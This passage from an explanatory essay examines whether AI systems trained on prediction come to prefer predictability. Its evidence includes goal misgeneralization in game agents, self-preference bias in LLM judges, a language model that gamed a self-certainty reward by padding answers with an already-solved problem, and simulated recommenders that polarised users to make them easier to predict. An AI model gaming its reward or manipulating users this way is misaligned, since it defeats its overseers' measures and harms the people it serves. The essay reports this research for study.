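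Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, made a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten example conversations in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently picked up the rule of always asking a question first.

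In each of these cases the learner followed a simple rule, but the rule's effect on the world depended on its content. The CoinRun agent left its levels about as cluttered as before, the shield collector built up a useless stockpile, and the tree chopper cleared the ground. None of them gave up reward to make its surroundings more predictable, and unlike the Tetris agents that Berseth and colleagues trained, none had been rewarded for predictability. These results are some evidence that agents learn simple goals more readily than complicated ones, but they aren't evidence that agents learn a goal of making the world simple. Shah, Varma and colleagues also define "goal" so that a model can pursue one without representing it internally or having any desire to achieve it.

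### Simple, or just easy to find?

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these same games, guesses that agents adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training. In a space with three weights, a goal that fixes one of them leaves a plane of settings that work, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to reach the plane. The post applies the idea behind simplicity bias to goals but reports no test of it. A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more, because a rule that starts earning reward early gets a head start, however many weights it needs.

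Networks may also pursue whatever they can most easily detect. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. "Yellow" and "line" are about equally short in English, but a network that takes pixels as input can read a colour directly, while it has to combine many pixels to recognise a line.

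Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They gave it the beginnings of film reviews to continue. In one task, it earned reward for a positive continuation if the review's score was above 6 out of 10, and for a negative one otherwise. The prompts with high scores also contained the word "review", so the model could earn the same reward by using that word instead of the score.

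The study measured how extractable a feature was by training a classifier to detect it from what GPT-2 had already learned, then counting the bits needed to describe the classifier and its answers. Fewer bits meant the feature was easier to extract. The model relied more on the intended feature when that feature was easier to extract than the misleading one.

Counterexamples also helped, and harder features needed more of them. In the scoring task, a counterexample was a prompt with the word "review" and a low score. When the intended feature was the choice between "film" and "movie", the model needed counterexamples in about 1% of its training prompts to do well when the misleading feature appeared alone. It needed them in about 5% when the intended feature was the score, and 50% when it involved counting spaces. Even then, the model may just have learned to write negative text every time.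 Cruz and colleagues warn that they tested one pair of features at a time and discarded training runs that failed to produce a good model.

Extractability is a kind of description length, measured relative to what the network already knows. A programmer can count spaces with one line of code, yet this was the hardest of those three features for GPT-2. A concept that comes up constantly in a model's training text is probably easy for it to use. Language models can therefore still have a simplicity bias under the rival explanation, but different goals are likely to count as simple. If an AI picks its goals partly by how easily it can detect them, familiar human concepts have an advantage over molecular squiggles.

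Researchers could separate the explanations by training two copies of a language model on different text, giving only one copy many exercises in counting spaces, and then training both with the same ambiguous reward. If only the practised copy learned to go by the number of spaces, familiarity would explain the difference. They could also train CoinRun agents on identical levels while varying the strength of the simplicity bias, as Mingard and colleagues did with small networks. If agents with a weaker bias learned "go right" less often but still played competently, this would be much more direct evidence that simplicity bias helps determine what agents pursue.

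### Is the simplest function the wrong one?

A common argument for the danger of AI is that an enormous number of possible AIs would pass any test during training but behave very differently afterwards, so developers have little chance of getting the one they want. The blogger Zack M. Davis objects that this ignores inductive bias. Nearly all the functions that fit the data are extremely complicated, and training hardly ever finds them. In Davis's view, anyone who expects a misaligned AI has to show that the simplest function that fits the training data is misaligned.

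Davis doesn't think AI is safe, and he calls the situation terrifying. But he thinks the difficulty lies in the data, because nobody knows what training data would imply the behaviour people want. His critics reply that the danger is about as great either way. They argue that several fairly simple functions might fit the same data, and that a function that looks bizarre to people might be simple in a way people don't recognise. The critics also think developers should have to show that the simplest function is safe.

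The CoinRun result partly supports each side. The simplest rule that fit the training levels was the wrong one, which is what Davis asks his opponents to demonstrate. But anyone who looked at the levels could have seen the problem, since the coin was always at the right-hand end, and changing a few levels mostly fixed it. Davis believes people can learn a lot about what a model will do by looking at its data. He accepts that this won't work once AIs train other AIs on data they generate too fast for anyone to check.

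His objection is harder to answer for someone who expects an AI to want order. The simplest function would have to seek order, not just differ from the one its designers intended. The agents in these experiments went wrong by pursuing things that had accompanied reward in their own training, such as moving right, picking up shields or chopping trees. A warehouse robot might learn to pursue tidiness in the same way if tidy shelves always accompanied fast deliveries and were easier to detect.

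## Do models trained to predict come to favour the predictable?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something that accompanied its reward. Language models are a more direct test, because their first stage of training reduces surprise itself. If training criteria tend to become things a system wants, language models should favour predictable text, and perhaps a predictable world.

There is some evidence that models trained to predict favour predictable text. Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight of these judges with people. It used 33,000 conversations in which people saw answers from two models and said which was better. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred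 the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges.

The judges didn't know who had written what, so Wataoka and colleagues suspected that they were responding to familiarity. The researchers measured familiarity by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits, so familiar text scores low. Most of the judges they could test chose the answer with lower perplexity more often than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most also favoured their own answers about as much as other answers. A model may therefore favour its own writing only because that writing is more predictable to it. However, this analysis leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities.

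### What remains after the controls

A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because it fails to detect the error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of maths problems, the largest Qwen model they tested gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being better and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only 20 points could be attributed to self-preference. A small Llama model rated other models' wrong answers slightly higher than its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

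This result is weaker evidence against a preference for familiar text. A judge that favours low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it, will also favour other models' wrong answers when their perplexity is low. Subtracting the judge's support for those answers therefore removes the effect of this preference along with the effect of its genuine mistakes about which answer is right.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured familiarity directly in *Who Judges Matters*, using 9,312 judgments from four families of models. No judge saw its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did. They also predicted those answers better, giving each token (a word or part of one) a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect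 of sharing a family shrank by 61%.

The researchers warn that this doesn't show that familiarity causes the bias, since models with similar training might share both writing habits and standards of quality. Varying the predictability of answers while keeping their quality fixed would help test this. The bias is also small compared with the effect of answer order. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the judges' verdicts changed on 55.4% of pairs.

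Another study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested judges on content without prose. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 sentences. The models had recognisable tastes, and a simple classifier could identify which model had picked a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had picked them. After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the harshness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, Chae and colleagues found that judges preferred their own sets by 0.003 points. So if judges like the familiar, that preference may not extend beyond wording to the choice of content.

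Labels saying who had picked a set had a much larger effect. Judges gave sets an average of about 4.9 when told that they had picked the sets themselves and 4.5 when told that another language model had, whether or not this was true. Familiarity can't explain the difference, because the sets were the same. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, found that revealing who wrote an answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Every judge in that study ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them.

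Perplexity also explains little of why judges often prefer answers in English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) told judges to ignore the language of the answers, but most still favoured English when the question was in English. For one judge designed for many languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. This judge leaned toward English even when the English and Chinese answers were equally predictable.

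Models' bias toward their own answers seems to begin with learning to predict. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with the combined verdict of three strong models. A small Llama model that had only learned to predict text overrated its own answers by 25.6 points, while the version further trained as an assistant overrated its own by 0.2 points. In another experiment, having a different model rewrite both answers in the same style cut the judge's bias from 18.7 points to 7.2. If pretraining gives models a preference for their own phrasing, ordinary later training can apparently remove most of it, at least in some models.

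The effect of model size is less clear. Chen and colleagues found a bias of 41.7 points in a Qwen model with half a billion weights and only 2.1 points in one with 14 billion. Roytburg and colleagues, who looked only at cases where the judge's answer was worse, found that larger models tended to show more self-preference after they applied their control.

### Would a judge go out of its way?

A judge that favours familiar text loses some accuracy, but like the image networks that relied on an unreliable clue, it need not have made that trade-off deliberately. It also has nothing to plan, because both texts already exist and its verdict doesn't make them, or anything else, more predictable.

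The judging bias appears in many settings, from summaries to translations. It also appears when the judge receives no reward, but that proves as little here as it did for the tidying robot. Of the four tests for a preference, the bias clearly passes only the one about new settings, which a broad habit would also pass.

A better test would let the model act. Researchers could give it a limited budget and have it buy one of two reports. One is in the model's own style but useless for its task, and the other is in an awkward style but contains what it needs. If the model kept buying the familiar report even though it understood that only the other would help, that would be much better evidence that it wanted familiar text.

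### Paying a model to be certain

Some researchers have made predictability the reward. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained language models on maths problems without telling them whether their answers were right. The reward was self-certainty, which measures how far a model's predictions for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the self-certainty at one position is

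−(1/V) × (sum over all tokens of log₂(V × p)),

where p is the probability the model gives each token, and the reward is the average over the whole answer. Suppose there are only four tokens. A model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a self-certainty of 0. If it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its self-certainty is 0.62 bits, and if it gives one 0.97 and the others 0.01, it is 2.99 bits. The formula takes no account of whether the favoured token is correct.

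For each problem, the model wrote seven answers, and training made the ones with above-average certainty more likely. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights went from 54.4% to 61.2% on one maths test, close to the 63.6% it reached when rewarded for correct answers instead. Although it had trained only on maths, its score on one coding test also rose, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the model rewarded for correct maths answers fell to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues think that rewarding certainty encouraged the model to write explanations that it could follow itself.

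Later studies found that the gains often don't last. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *No Free Lunch* (2025), most models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, sometimes below their starting performance. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better, and models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse. As training continued, the models used fewer words like "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders. Models are usually uncertain at those points, so a reward for certainty discourages such words.

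*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains both the rise and the fall by showing that all rewards of this kind make a model's most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model answers 12 on 60% of tries and 15 on the other 40%, and each round of training squares the odds. The odds in favour of 12 go from 1.5 to 2.25, then to about 5.1 and 25.6, so after three rounds the model answers 12 about 96% of the time. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 96% if 12 is correct and falls from 40% to 4% if 15 is correct, but the reward is equally high in both cases.

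In these experiments, every method eventually collapsed, and the timing depended mostly on how well the model's initial confidence matched the truth. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes a model whose self-certainty on one problem rose from 93.74 at its best point in training to 101.60 at the end, yet it still got the answer wrong after checking it repeatedly.

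Zhao and colleagues saw a more elaborate failure when a fixed copy of the original model measured the certainty. After about 100 steps, the model in training began to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answers. This easy text raised the average certainty, and so the reward, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model in training measured its own certainty, so that the measure changed along with the model.

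The padding resembles what the surprise-minimising agents did in Tetris, since the model filled its surroundings with things that were easy to predict. But those surroundings were only the model's own answer, and the padding earned reward. Nobody tested whether these models would keep padding without the reward, or whether they would choose easy problems over useful ones.

### Choosing which potion to brew

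Other models have faced this kind of choice without being specially trained for certainty. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe, which required two or four ingredients in the right order. Nobody told the players which potions to learn or that a test on all six would follow.

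People tried most of the potions and gradually learned many of the recipes. Three of the models picked the same potion almost every time. In the table, the number of potions in use is the number of equally popular potions that would give the same average entropy as the actual choices.

| | Repeated the last potion | Potions in use | Correct while playing | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
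| People | 54% | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually learned one easy recipe and repeated it for the rest of the game, like someone who finds a dark room and stays there. It repeated itself even more when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

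But a preference for the predictable is only one possible explanation. GPT-5 may have repeated a known recipe just to brew potions successfully. That explains Claude's choices less well, since it kept picking the first potion on the list and almost never brewed it. The resulting empty flask was predictable, but Claude may just have been continuing a pattern, because its earlier choices were part of each new prompt.

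The differences between the models are probably more informative. All of them first learned to predict text, but Gemini explored nearly as widely as people did and learned almost every recipe. So learning to predict doesn't always make a model stick to what it knows. Centaur, which its makers trained on human choices in psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people did. These models are more than a year old, though Molinaro and colleagues got similar results when GPT-5.4 played the version of the game made for people.

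A small change to the game would distinguish between the explanations. One potion would always fail, another would succeed at random half the time, and the order of the list would change every turn. A model that wanted success would choose the potion that sometimes works, and one that wanted predictable results would choose the potion that always fails.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

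In pretraining, a model can't make the upcoming text more predictable, because people have already written it. The model can reduce its loss only by predicting each token better.

Predictions affect events once people use them. A traffic app that forecasts a jam, for example, sends drivers down other roads. But if training scores each forecast separately and treats each day's traffic as given, it rewards a forecast for being right today, not for making tomorrow's traffic easier to forecast.

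This changes when the reward is added up or averaged over time, as it was for the model that padded its answers. If an answer has 200 tokens with an average certainty of 15, and the model adds 200 tokens of easy text with an average of 25, the average for the whole answer rises to 20. The token that starts the new problem doesn't increase the reward by itself, but the text after it does, and a reward for the whole answer reinforces that token along with the text.

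Scoring each prediction separately isn't a complete safeguard. Suppose the app's makers retrain it every month on traffic that its own forecasts have changed. It could settle on forecasts that are accurate only because drivers respond to them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when repeated retraining settles on stable forecasts. Those forecasts don't necessarily have the lowest possible error, so the process doesn't amount to a search for a predictable world.

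A company might also train many predictors and keep copying those with the best long-run scores. This selection can favour predictors that make their own task easier, even if each trains on one prediction at a time. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this effect in simple simulations. Its remedy was to move the learners between environments, so that a learner didn't benefit from the changes it had made.

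### Do recommender systems make people predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks something like this has already happened to people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that an algorithm that picks posts or videos to maximize clicks will learn to make its users more predictable, as well as to please them, because it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push users toward extremes.

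Whether a recommender has this incentive depends on how far into the future its reward extends. Suppose a user gets one video a day and clicks on half of the ordinary ones. The user would click on only 40% of angry political videos for the first ten days, but they would change the user's tastes and raise the rate to 70% after that. A recommender that maximises only today's clicks always picks the ordinary video. One that maximises total clicks over 30 days picks the angry videos, because their expected total is 4 + 14 = 18 clicks, compared with 15 for ordinary ones. The angry videos have the higher expected total over any period longer than 15 days.

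Simulated recommenders have learned to make their users more predictable. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on artificial users whose opinions could shift. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations because this made its later ones succeed more reliably. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) studied the same incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They found that penalising a recommender for moving users' preferences too far could prevent the manipulation while still producing plenty of engagement. These simulations show that the incentive is real, but their designers decided how easily the users' tastes would change.

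Evidence from real users is more mixed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, provides the best support for Russell, from an experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their own listening, and others got the most popular podcasts. Personal recommendations led people to listen to more podcasts, but lowered the entropy of each person's choices by more than a tenth. People's choices also seemed to change in parts of the app the experiment didn't control. Still, people may have narrowed their listening because they had found podcasts that suited their existing tastes, and the experiment doesn't show that the recommender was trying to narrow it.

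Experiments with social media feeds and video recommendations have mostly found little effect on political opinion. For three months around the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds to chronological order. These people spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't change significantly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 people use a video site modelled on YouTube, and found that slanted recommendations had limited effects on their opinions. Neither experiment rules out slow changes over several years, and neither measured whether people had become easier to predict.

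So Russell seems right about the incentive, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed how real recommenders behave. To test his claim, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on the day's clicks or to one trained on a year's. A separate model would then try to predict what both groups chose, including on other sites. If the second group became easier to predict, the long-term reward would be the likely cause. But even that recommender would favour predictable users only as a means to clicks. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but having more users like that would not increase its reward.
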